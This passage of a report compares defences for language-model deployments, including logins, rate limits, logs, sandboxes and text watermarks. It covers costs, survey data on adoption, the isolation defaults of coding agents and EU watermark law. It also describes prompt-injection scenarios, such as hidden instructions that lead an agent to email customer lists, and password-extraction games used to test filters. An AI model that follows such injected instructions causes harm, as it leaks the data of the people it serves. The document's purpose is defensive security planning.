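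The low maintenance rating for sandboxes is doubtful by that standard. A new tool often needs access to new files or addresses, so the sandbox's policy has to change with it, which would make the rating at least medium. Brodt and colleagues rate data isolation as high-maintenance partly because its policies must keep up with new features. Their low rating for sandboxes fits the software better than the policy. They give no ratings for logins, rate limits or watermarks.

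### Does stronger mean dearer?

Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *A2AS*, argue that designs like CaMeL add delay and token costs, and require so much restructuring that they may be impractical in many deployments. They are promoting an alternative that relies partly on the model's own judgement, and they don't measure any of these effects. Their objection has some basis, since CaMeL reduced task success in independent tests. But the stronger of the five defences don't always cost more. In the table, "no good figure" means that there is no measurement an organisation could safely apply to its own system.

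| Defence | First installation | Computing | Upkeep | Friction for legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Low with an existing login system; no good figure | Very low; no good figure | Keys, accounts and repairs; no good figure | Extra login steps; no good figure |
| Rate limiting | Low at an existing gateway; no good figure | Two stored numbers per account | Tuning and exceptions; no good figure | A fixed ten-cent cap interrupted 9 of 24 agent tasks |
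| Logging | Low at the gateway, higher for tool actions; no good figure | Mainly storage; no good figure | Reviewing alerts; no good figure | Less privacy; no good figure |
| Sandboxing | High by expert judgement; no good figure | 50–200 MB for a light container, and usually 2–4 seconds to start | Revising the policy; no good figure | 84% fewer permission prompts at Anthropic; no good figure for blocked work |
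| Watermarking | Needs control of token selection; no good figure | 0.6–4.4% more time for SynthID-Text | Old keys and detectors; no good figure | No significant change in Gemini ratings, but lower factual accuracy in a controlled test |

Removing a permission is a cheap, strong defence. If an assistant only needs to summarise web pages, an administrator can remove its access to email in minutes, with no extra computing. Hidden instructions can't make it send an email after that. The employee then has to email the summary by hand. Brodt and colleagues give limiting tools a high deployment rating, but that rating is for more elaborate software that changes the agent's permissions at each step.

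Weak defences can also take a lot of work to build or maintain. A watermark requires control of the model's token selection and years of key management, yet a determined user can remove it by rewriting the text. Filters for injected instructions are easy to install, but Brodt and colleagues rate the effort of maintaining them as high because attackers keep changing the wording.

The claim is better supported for friction. Brodt and colleagues conclude that strong prevention reduces usability, although this partly follows from their definitions, under which any protection that works by imposing hard limits on what the system can do has a high usability impact. But a sandbox can reduce friction, as the fall in permission prompts at Anthropic suggests.

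Installing a sandbox is expensive, but the cost also depends on who builds it. Claude Code comes with one that Anthropic has paid to engineer, so customers mainly have to turn it on and choose what to allow. Companies such as E2B and Modal sell sandboxes as a service. The customer still has to maintain the list of permitted files and addresses, because the vendor doesn't know which suppliers the customer's employees need to contact.

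## How widely is each defence used, and why?

Organisations have mostly adopted the defences that come with software they already use. In recent surveys, about half of firms monitor their AI agents or restrict their permissions, while fewer than a third isolate even the riskiest agents. Of the three leading model providers, only Google watermarked text before 2026, when a new requirement in European law led Anthropic and OpenAI to start. The survey figures are rough because most samples are small or self-selected, and several surveys come from companies that sell security products.

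### What the surveys measured

The most representative sample comes from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses for the British government (DSIT and the Home Office) between August and December 2025. Among those using AI, adopting it or considering it, 24% had security practices or processes to manage its risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. The question doesn't separate simple controls, such as logins, from stronger ones, such as sandboxes. About a third of the group had not yet adopted any AI tool, so some had nothing to secure yet.

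In IBM's yearly study of data breaches, only 40% of organisations applied access controls to AI models and data, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*. All 602 organisations in the sample had suffered a breach, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Organisations that have not had a breach may use access controls more often.

ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports a more striking figure from the same study: 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls. IBM (2025) put the share at 97% a year earlier. Neither figure shows that missing controls caused the breaches, and a company is also likely to judge its controls inadequate after a breach.

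*The agent security gap*, from the technology publication VentureBeat, reports a June 2026 survey of 107 people at firms with more than 100 employees. Of these firms, 47% observed what their agents did, 49% enforced limited permissions while the agents ran, and 30% put their highest-risk agents in sandboxes. Sandboxing was less common in firms with more than 1,000 employees (20%) than in smaller ones (35%), but only about 36 firms were that large, so the 20% represents about seven firms. A summary of another VentureBeat survey, about how well firms can contain a rogue agent, gives 65% for enforced permissions and only 18% for isolation.

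Answers about logging depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), 84% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said they could see how AI systems accessed their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took. The second question better reflects what an investigator needs after a prompt injection. Fast responses are rarer still. In Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 32.2% of respondents said they could automatically detect and contain an agent's unauthorised action within minutes, and 54.5% needed hours.

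The best recent figures on usage limits concern spending by agents. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) describes a VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises. In the survey, 30% relied on budget caps or throttling built into their platform, and 25% had built their own gateway to stop runaway agents. A quarter sent heavy work to cheaper models, which lowers the bill but doesn't cap it. The remaining 21% could only see the spending afterwards. These shares add up to about 100%, so each respondent apparently named one main method, and some of the firms that use cheaper models may also have a cap.

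| What organisations reported | Share | Who answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some practice for managing AI's security risks | 24% | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI | DSIT and the Home Office |
| Access controls on AI models and data | 40% | 602 organisations that had suffered a breach | Emerging Europe, from IBM's study |
| Limited permissions enforced while agents run | 49% | 107 self-selected firms | VentureBeat |
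| Ability to audit every action an agent takes | 49% | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Help Net Security |
| A built-in cap or custom gateway as the main control on agent spending | 55% | 107 enterprises | Plumb |
| Sandboxes for the highest-risk agents | 30% | 107 self-selected firms | VentureBeat |

The rows come from different samples and questions, so they aren't a ranking. There are no reliable figures for how many organisations limit each user's requests to a chatbot, log the documents their agents retrieve, or control which addresses their tools can contact. There is also no reliable figure for the share of generated text that carries a watermark.

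### Controls that organisations already have

Most firms get their protection from a supplier they already pay. In VentureBeat's June survey, 82% named a model or cloud provider's own controls as their main security layer for agents, while each specialist security product had a low single-digit share. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* describes a separate assessment, which found that the best-defended agents with large attack surfaces mostly inherited their protection from business platforms that had separate customer areas, access rules and audit records long before AI was added.

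Logins and logs spread faster than sandboxes partly because many large businesses already have the systems they need. According to DSIT and the Home Office, 90% of large British businesses require two-factor authentication somewhere on their network or in their applications, and 91% do some security monitoring. Connecting a chatbot to these systems takes little work. Among all businesses, the shares are 47% and 48%, so many small firms would have to set up these systems first.

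Systems built for employees fit agents less well. Only 32% of the firms in VentureBeat's survey gave every agent its own managed identity, and 69% had some agents that shared credentials. When two agents use the same key, the log can't show which one opened a file. Among firms with shared credentials, 63.5% had suffered an incident or a near-miss, compared with 40.9% of those where every agent had its own identity. The second group had only 22 firms, and well-organised firms may avoid incidents for other reasons.

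Worry about disruption also slows adoption. Most of the 1,100 decision-makers agreed that limiting what AI can reach matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a company that sells software for containing breaches, told Help Net Security that firms don't want to disrupt a useful agent, so they plan to tighten its permissions once they understand it better but rarely do.

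Developers make similar compromises with credentials. The password-manager company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports that 40% of the developers surveyed gave agents access that stayed live after the task ended, and about a quarter wrote credentials directly into scripts or configuration files. 1Password's Jason Meller concluded that security has to become the easy option. 1Password has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells products meant to make security easy, but the popularity of built-in controls in VentureBeat's survey also suggests this.

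Incidents can overcome this reluctance, at least for a while. Of the firms that had suffered an incident or near-miss, 42.1% planned to add or replace agent security tools within 90 days, compared with 14.0% of the others. The tools they considered didn't necessarily address what had failed. Among firms with shared credentials that had already had an incident, only about one in ten was considering a product for managing agents' identities.

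### Default settings in coding agents

Coding agents run commands on a programmer's computer, so they need isolation. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (April 2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found no agreed standard for isolating them.

| Isolation | Agents |
|---|---|
| None, with commands running in the user's own shell | Gemini CLI, Aider, OpenCode |
| A fresh process for each command | mini-swe-agent |
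| A sandbox enforced by the operating system | Codex CLI |
| A Docker container | SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover, Prometheus |
| A separate history of file changes, for undoing mistakes | Cline |
| Edits held in memory instead of written to disk | Moatless Tools |
| Not needed, because the model never runs commands | Agentless |

Several of the agents that run in containers were built for research benchmarks, where every run has to start from an identical copy of the software. A container provides that copy, so their developers had a reason besides security to use one. An agent for everyday programming has to work with the user's own files and tools, and a container can make that harder. Of the five agents in the table that programmers mainly use interactively (Gemini CLI, Aider, OpenCode, Codex CLI and Cline), only Codex CLI had a boundary that the operating system enforced.

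The other four relied on people or rules. Aider's user chose which files to edit and reviewed the changes. Gemini CLI and OpenCode checked each tool call against a policy and might ask the user to approve it, which exposed them to approval fatigue. Cline's file history let a user reverse a bad edit, but not undo the leak of a password. Codex CLI added a second model that scored the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100 and blocked anything above 80.

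Rombaut left out Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program. Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code's local sandbox as opt-in for individual developers, who have to open the sandbox panel and choose a mode unless their employer has enforced the setting centrally. Cloud sessions run by default in an isolated virtual machine that Anthropic manages, but a company that routes them to its own infrastructure has to provide the isolation itself.

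Claude Code's built-in local sandbox restricts only the shell commands Claude runs. The agent's own file tools, MCP servers and automatic scripts still run directly on the computer. To isolate these too, the developer has to run the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program that is still in beta. An employer can enforce the built-in sandbox through Claude Code's settings, but needs device-management software to stop staff from running the agent outside an approved container.

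Compatibility problems make it harder to turn such a sandbox on for everyone. Claude Code's doesn't work on native Windows, and Linux users have to install two extra packages first. Claude Cowork's virtual machine is on by default. The popular open-source agent OpenClaw has no sandbox by default and runs with extensive rights on the user's computer, according to TechTarget's *How to fix cybersecurity's agentic AI identity crisis*.

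Default settings matter most for users who never open the settings page. No public figures show what share of Claude Code users have turned on its sandbox, so the effect of changing the default can't be calculated.

### OpenAI's unused watermark

A company that sets a spending cap avoids surprise bills, and one that sandboxes an agent mainly protects its own files. With watermarking, by contrast, the model's provider has to build the mark, maintain the keys and answer complaints, while much of the benefit goes to teachers, publishers and readers who may never pay the provider anything.

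OpenAI's history shows how long this can delay a working tool. Scott Aaronson developed a text watermark while working at the company and described it publicly in late 2022. OpenAI had not released it by August 2024, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the tool had been ready for about a year. According to internal documents cited by the newspaper, it was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough text.

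In a survey OpenAI commissioned in 2023, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But in a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use the service less if it watermarked text and a rival didn't.

OpenAI responded to the article by publishing its objections. It said the watermark withstood local changes such as paraphrasing, but that someone could defeat it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or having ChatGPT insert a special character between words and then deleting it. OpenAI was also concerned that a watermark might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. It said it was studying other methods, including signed metadata.

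Those objections still apply, since the same kinds of rewriting weaken today's watermarks, but the law had changed by October 2026, when OpenAI announced textGrain. OpenAI applies the new watermark by default only to eligible output in the European Union, which suggests that legal duty influenced the decision more than any new confidence in watermarks.

### The cost of marking alone

The survey result describes a collective problem. Suppose two similar providers would each gain a small benefit b, perhaps in reputation, from marking text. A provider that marks alone also loses users worth L to its rival, which gains L. The table shows the first provider's gain or loss in each case.

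| | Rival marks | Rival does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider marks** | b | b − L |
| **Provider does not mark** | L | 0 |

If L is larger than b, the provider does better without a watermark whatever its rival does. With b = 1 and L = 5, not watermarking gives the provider 5 instead of 1 if the rival watermarks, and 0 instead of −4 if it doesn't. The rival faces the same choice, so neither watermarks and both get 0, although each would get 1 if both did (a prisoner's dilemma).

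Watermarking may drive away fewer users than their answers implied. Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024 without waiting for its rivals, and its live test found no significant change in users' ratings. However, the test didn't measure how many people left, and few users would notice the mark. A watermark also gives students little reason to switch chatbots if their teachers can't use the detector. Wider access to detectors would make the mark more useful to schools but could lead more users to avoid it.

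A provider could also lose customers who believe that watermarking degrades AI writing, even if that belief is false. After Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts rejected this claim. Controlled tests have since given some support to a narrower worry about factual accuracy.

A law that covers every provider removes most of L, because users can't avoid the watermark by switching to a competitor. Some of L remains because anyone can still run an unmarked open model at home.

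### What the law requires for text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as artificial. Systems that entered the EU market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date, while those already on sale had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The four-month extension was a compromise between the six months proposed by the European Commission and the three proposed by the Parliament, according to William Fry's *EU AI Act Omnibus deal reached*.

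The Act doesn't prescribe a marking technique. ChannelNews' *AI Act : comment l'article 50 impose le marquage des contenus* says the marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. That wording allows for the weaknesses of text marks, such as their failure on short answers. The Act also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied, so a grammar checker doesn't have to mark the sentences it corrects.

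The voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in June 2026 is more specific. It calls for at least two layers: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. For text, the metadata applies only where there is a file to hold it, such as a document. An answer copied from a chat window carries no metadata, so identifying it depends on the watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the choice of words.

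The Commission judged the code adequate in July, but signing it isn't conclusive proof of compliance, as Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* notes. Providers may use another method if they can show that it meets Article 50. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, which could easily outweigh the loss of users from marking.

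The duty can also reach companies that don't build models, because the Act's definition of a provider includes a firm that commissions an AI system and sells it under its own name. Such a firm usually can't watermark the output of another company's model itself, so it has good reason to choose a model whose output is already watermarked. Model companies may then add watermarks partly to keep business customers.

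Organisations that only use a system have a narrower duty. According to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), they must disclose that text is AI-generated when they publish it on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A visible statement can satisfy this duty, which usually does not cover ordinary marketing copy.

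China acted earlier and relies more on visible labels. Its labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. A service that generates text must normally put a visible notice in or around the text, and must put a hidden label in the metadata of generated files. The measures encourage digital watermarks but don't require them. A provider can supply text without the visible notice if the user asks for it, but must make the user responsible for labelling it and keep a log of who received it for at least six months.

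California's AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detector and build hidden disclosures into the images, video and audio their systems generate. The Act does not cover text. A 2025 amendment moved its starting date from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

| Law | Start | Does it cover text? | What it accepts for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for existing ones | Yes | Any adequate machine-readable mark. The voluntary code calls for a watermark, plus signed metadata where a file can hold it |
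| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Yes | A visible notice, plus hidden metadata in files. Watermarks are optional |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, as amended in 2025 | No | Not applicable |

A chatbot could therefore comply in China with a line of text that any user can delete, but that line alone would not meet the EU code. None of the three laws makes a watermark hard to remove. Under the EU rule, content already in circulation before 2 August 2026 needs no mark, although the Commission recommends adding one where feasible, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

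### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU Act also requires record-keeping, but only for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control access to essential services. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their working lives. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise.

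These duties do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Most of the duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, so an employer that planned to add logging by then has at least 16 more months.

Even then, the Act will require only logs that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, not a full transcript of every conversation. In many cases, tool calls, model versions and policy decisions may be enough. The Act has no equivalent rule naming sandboxes or spending caps. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and leaves the choice of controls largely to the provider.

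An ordinary customer-service chatbot usually falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category, so the Act imposes no general duty on its operator to keep logs. European privacy law already applies, and it forbids the operator from keeping personal data longer than necessary.

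## In what order should an organisation add these defences?

Few organisations can add every defence at once, so most must choose which risks to leave unaddressed for a few months. One approach starts with logins, usage limits and logs, which are quick to add and stop the most common losses. The other starts by restricting what the model can access, because one wrong action by an agent can cost more than years of stolen model use.

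### The case for starting with the basics

The best-documented losses didn't require sophisticated attacks. Operators left thousands of model servers open to strangers, and thieves with stolen keys ran up bills as high as nearly a million dollars. Prompt injection is much rarer in public records. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it wouldn't have made OWASP's current list of ten risks if OWASP had ranked them only by the number of recorded incidents.

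The other defences also depend on the basics. A sandbox that lets an assistant read only one customer's records works only if the system can identify that customer. An organisation without logs can't tell how often anyone attacks it, so it can't judge whether a sandbox is worth the money.

Setup time matters too. A team can often set up a gateway with logins and caps within days, while a sandbox with a well-chosen policy may take months. If the team builds the sandbox first, anyone with a leaked key can use the model without a cap in the meantime.

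### The case for starting with containment

Once a model can act through tools, a single request can do all the damage. If a hidden instruction makes an agent email the customer list to a stranger, logins and rate limits don't stop it, and the log only records the email after it has been sent.

Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, reaches a similar conclusion in OWASP's (2026) announcement of the new edition. He wants security teams to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

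OWASP attributes the low number of recorded injections to experienced teams already working hard to stop them, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. If so, the low count reflects those teams' defences and is a poor reason for an organisation without them to skip containment. The explanation is hard to test, though, because the count would also be low if such attacks were rare.

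Waiting is risky too, because firms that plan to tighten an agent's permissions later rarely do, as Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara observed.

### What divides the two views

A rough formula shows where the disagreement lies:

yearly loss = attempts that get through × chance that each succeeds × loss per success

Rate limits reduce the first term, and sandboxes mainly reduce the last. Suppose a thief uses a stolen key to make 100,000 requests that cost ten cents each. A cap of 5,000 requests would cut the bill from $10,000 to $500. But if one email can leak data worth $2 million, a cap can't give similar protection unless it blocks every request.

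The right starting point therefore depends on what the model can access and how much damage one failure could do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that the authority an organisation gives a model often predicts risk better than the model's size does. A jailbreak that works reliably on an isolated chatbot may matter less than an injection that rarely works against an agent with access to email and production systems. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang find that risks are most urgent when the same model reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can take actions.

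An organisation can tie each defence to an event. It needs a login, a spending cap and a log before outsiders can reach the model, and containment for any tool that can do serious damage before connecting it. A team that launches a plain chatbot in March and gives it email access in June can add the first three by March and containment by June. A team whose first project is a coding agent needs all four from the first day.

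### How published guidance sets priorities

OWASP's current list ranks risks, not defences. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order as:

1. Prompt injection
2. Disclosure of sensitive information
3. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than is safe
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption, which includes runaway bills
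7. Misinformation
8. Exposure of hidden context
9. Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, which many systems use to look up documents
10. Improper handling of output

A quick defence can come before one that addresses a higher-ranked risk. If a spending cap takes an afternoon to set up and a sandbox takes three months, it makes sense to set the cap first, even though it addresses the risk ranked sixth.

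Earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners. ReversingLabs reports that for this edition the project also collected 7,714 incident records, 6,639 of which were detailed enough to classify. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, says expert judgement and the records match most clearly on excessive agency, and concludes that enterprises should start there. Larry Maccherone, quoted by ReversingLabs, objects that limiting an AI system's agency also limits its ability to find and fix its own security gaps. That concern is reasonable for an agent whose job is to find flaws, but a support assistant doesn't need permission to email strangers in order to find or fix security gaps.

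OWASP has a separate list of risks for agents. Microsoft helped shape the list, and its *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes the first entry as redirecting an agent's goals through injected instructions. The list also follows a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task. TechRepublic advises organisations to begin with threat modelling, working out who might attack a system and how, before they deploy any agent.

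Britain's National Cyber Security Centre favours safeguards outside the model, but this preference does not set an order for adding them. The US standards body NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe as providing a shared vocabulary and categories of mitigation.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang come closest to giving an order. For each of seven kinds of deployment, they name a priority level and the first controls to implement. These are four of the seven:

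| Deployment | Priority | First controls |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot without tools | Medium | Abuse monitoring, well-calibrated refusals, rate limits, safety filters |
| Assistant that searches private company documents | High | Access checks before the search, labels showing where text came from, isolation of untrusted text, logging |
| Coding assistant with a terminal | High | Sandboxing, minimal permissions, approval of commands, rules on which code to trust |
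| Agent with email, calendar or browser | High | Narrow tool permissions, human confirmation, careful handling of untrusted text, logs of actions |

The table supports starting with the basics for the chatbot and with containment for the coding assistant. It doesn't rank the controls within a row. It also doesn't list a login for any of these deployments, perhaps because an assistant that reads someone's email or private documents must already have identified that person.

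### Severity scores in the 2025 review

Moia and colleagues scored 52 threats using both the OWASP Risk Rating and CVSS, the usual scale for software vulnerabilities. For the OWASP rating, they multiplied likelihood by technical impact to get a score of up to 81. CVSS scores go up to 10. Six threats were critical under OWASP and none were under CVSS. The table shows those six, along with model copying.

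| Threat | OWASP Risk Rating | CVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Making the system run an attacker's code | 60.8 (critical) | 8.3 (high) |
| Instructions that infect agents | 51.7 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |
| Attacks in several stages | 48.9 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |
| Compromised software that the model depends on | 48.9 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |
| Theft of an API key | 44.5 (critical) | 5.8 (medium) |
| Running up the victim's bill | 40.5 (critical) | 6.9 (medium) |
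| Copying a model by querying it | 13.4 (low) | 5.3 (medium) |

Stolen keys and inflated bills are rated critical on one scale and medium on the other, while attacks that make a system act rank near the top of both. The review therefore supports containment somewhat more than the basics. The two kinds of attack also overlap, because an attacker can steal a key by injecting an instruction.

The team then modelled threats for four specific systems. Impersonating a user scores 6.4 against a cloud application but 5.0 against a chatbot on the user's own device, because attacking the device requires physical access or malware. Running an attacker's code scores 7.1 for both the cloud application and an agent that assists users, and the suggested defences include isolation and minimal permissions.

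These scores measure severity, not value for money. Moia and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are subjective and leave out business impact, and that the team could not assess the cost or effectiveness of combining defences.

### Weighing security against usefulness

A system that blocks every request is perfectly secure and useless. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, propose a model called D-SEC that counts both effects. They work at Lakera, a company that sells protection for language models. D-SEC gives each defence a score:

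V = (1 − λ) × Q + λ × R

Q measures security, for example as the share of attackers who never succeed during a session. R measures usefulness, for example as the share of legitimate users who finish a session without being blocked. The organisation picks λ, a number between 0 and 1, and sets it higher the more it values usefulness.

Suppose a strict filter stops 90% of attackers and lets 70% of customers finish, while a mild one stops 60% and lets 98% finish. With λ at 0.5, their scores are almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.79. A bank that sets λ at 0.2 would choose the strict filter (0.86 against 0.68), and a shop that sets it at 0.8 would choose the mild one (0.90 against 0.74).

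The researchers tested their ideas with an online game in which players try to make a model reveal a password. In autumn 2024 they collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players, who faced three OpenAI models that are now old. The defences were a search for forbidden text, a second model call that judged the exchange, and a longer set of standing instructions. When the team tested the same attacks against each defence, all three defences blocked only 14.5% of them, so the defences caught different attacks.

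The most useful result for setting priorities is that, with the combined defence, ending each session after its third flag would have stopped 75% of the attacks that had escaped all three defences. The players behind those 75% had already been flagged three times before they found a prompt that worked.

The rule takes little work to add, but its effect on customers depends on the filter's false-alarm rate. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts and these errors are independent, a customer who sends 20 harmless prompts has about a 0.1% chance of reaching three flags. At a 10% rate, the chance is 32%. Pfister and colleagues built their harmless sessions by joining unrelated prompts, so an organisation would need to test the rule on its own traffic.

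The rule works best when the block applies to an account that is hard to replace, because otherwise an attacker can start a new session.

Narrowing a model's job helped as well. Against GPT-3.5, players beat an average of 1.95 levels when the model was a general assistant and 1.27 when it only summarised text. An organisation can narrow the model's job before it buys anything. However, longer security instructions shortened the model's ordinary answers, which R doesn't reflect when it counts only blocked sessions.

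D-SEC as tested treats every successful attack as equally serious. To compare a login with a sandbox, an organisation also needs to know how much harm each failure would cause.

### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a support assistant that can send email and issue refunds. The figures are invented. The company expects to lose $10,000 a year to stolen keys, $100,000 to a data leak through prompt injection (a 5% chance of losing $2 million) and $2,000 to text that someone falsely attributes to it. It adds a defence if it expects the defence to save more than it costs.

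The basics prevent 90% of the losses from stolen keys and 10% of the losses from leaks, which leaves an expected leak loss of $90,000. The sandbox prevents 80% of that remaining leak loss. The watermark prevents half of the losses from false attribution.

| Defence, in this order | Yearly cost | Yearly saving | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basics | $15,000 | $19,000 | +$4,000 |
| Sandbox | $60,000 | $72,000 | +$12,000 |
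| Watermark | $30,000 | $1,000 | −$29,000 |

The company should add the basics and the sandbox but not the watermark, unless the law requires a mark. In that case, it should look for the cheapest way to comply, which is probably to use a model whose provider already adds one.

The company would probably gain more from adding both the basics and a sandbox than from a sandbox alone. If a sandbox worked just as well without logins and logs, it would save $80,000 for $60,000, a net gain of $20,000, compared with $16,000 from both defences together. But if its effectiveness without them falls from 80% to below 76%, adding both is better. The real drop would probably be larger, because a sandbox that can't tell which customer it is serving has to let the assistant read every customer's records.

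The basics are also ready sooner. If the sandbox takes six months to build, having the basics during that time saves about $9,500.

If the chance of a leak is 1% instead of 5%, the sandbox saves only $14,400 and clearly fails the test. The basics fail too, because they save $11,000 and cost $15,000. Few companies would leave a refund tool without a login because of that result, and they would be right, since the $10,000 estimate covers stolen keys but not what strangers would do if they needed no key.

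Removing the email tool may be better than either. Suppose email accounts for 70% of the leak risk that remains after the basics, so removing it saves $63,000. Staff then have to send 10,000 emails a year by hand. At two minutes each and $40 an hour, that costs about $13,300, for a net gain of nearly $50,000, compared with $12,000 for the sandbox. With the email tool gone, the sandbox would save only $21,600 and would no longer be worth building. If the assistant sends more than about 38,000 emails a year, staff time costs so much that the sandbox becomes the better choice.

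The refund tool can keep a simple limit. If the payment software caps refunds at $50 each and 20 a day, a fooled assistant can give away at most $1,000 a day. Counting helps here because it limits the tool's actions, each of which has a known maximum cost.

### Three kinds of organisation

The case for starting with basic controls is clearest for a public chatbot without tools or private documents. The main risks are a large bill and forbidden answers, so the operator should begin with a spending cap, limits for each user and a log, then consider ending sessions after repeated flags. There are no tools to sandbox. Injection is still possible because, as Moia and colleagues point out, a user can unknowingly paste hidden instructions into the chat with text copied from a web page, but the damage stays small while the model can only reply. Before connecting the chatbot to company documents,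 the operator should make sure that a search returns only documents the user is allowed to read.

A firm that runs coding agents should start with containment. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend treating everything in a code repository, including comments, tests and build logs, as untrusted unless the developer decides otherwise. Staff probably have logins already, and some coding agents come with a sandbox, so on the first day the firm may only need to turn on the sandbox, move credentials out of its reach and cap spending on the model account. It can then add detailed logs of the agent's actions and require someone to approve changes before they enter the shared code. If an agent won't run inside the sandbox, the firm can limit it to suggesting code until that is fixed.

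A model provider needs identity checks, limits and monitoring before it opens its API, mainly to slow copying. The low score for copying in Moia and colleagues' review is a poor guide here because it leaves out commercial loss. The provider needs a sandbox for each customer's session before it lets its model run code or use tools. The provider can also add a watermark, and in the European Union it generally has to mark generated text in some form.

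A provider that publishes a model's weights has different priorities, because it can't limit how often people query their own copies. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest it start with signed files and safe loading software, so that users can check that nobody has tampered with the model.

### Unreliable estimates and minimum standards

The sandbox in the invented example pays for itself only if the yearly chance of a leak is above about 4.2%. The company assumed 5%, but it can't use its own history to check that figure. A company has a 60% chance of going ten years without a leak if the yearly risk is 5%, and a 90% chance if the risk is 1%. Ten years without a leak are therefore weak evidence for either figure, and few language model deployments are even five years old.

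Outside data doesn't settle whether a company should build the sandbox. The experts behind the OWASP list rank prompt injection first, but raw incident counts would leave it out of the top ten. Calculating with both a low and a high estimate of the risk is more honest, and it shows whether the decision changes. If it does, the company can look for a step that is worthwhile under both estimates, such as removing a tool that few people use.

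An average also doesn't show how bad a single loss would be. A $2 million leak once in 20 years averages $100,000 a year, but a firm with $500,000 in the bank might not survive it. It may be sensible for that firm to spend more on a sandbox than the average loss would justify. The firm's estimate may also omit harm to the customers whose data leaks, which would give the firm too little reason to protect them.

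For these cases, a minimum standard is better than a calculation. It also suits controls that take less work to add than to debate. A reasonable minimum would include a login on every service that isn't deliberately public, a spending cap on every account and a record of every action a tool takes. For irreversible actions, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also recommend human approval and a pre-launch review to confirm that the user sees an accurate preview of what the agent is about to do.

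A standard can waste money if it ignores what each system can reach. Requiring a sandbox for every deployment, for example, would add expense to the plain chatbot for no benefit. Limiting the requirement to systems with tools would avoid this and still cover the coding agent.
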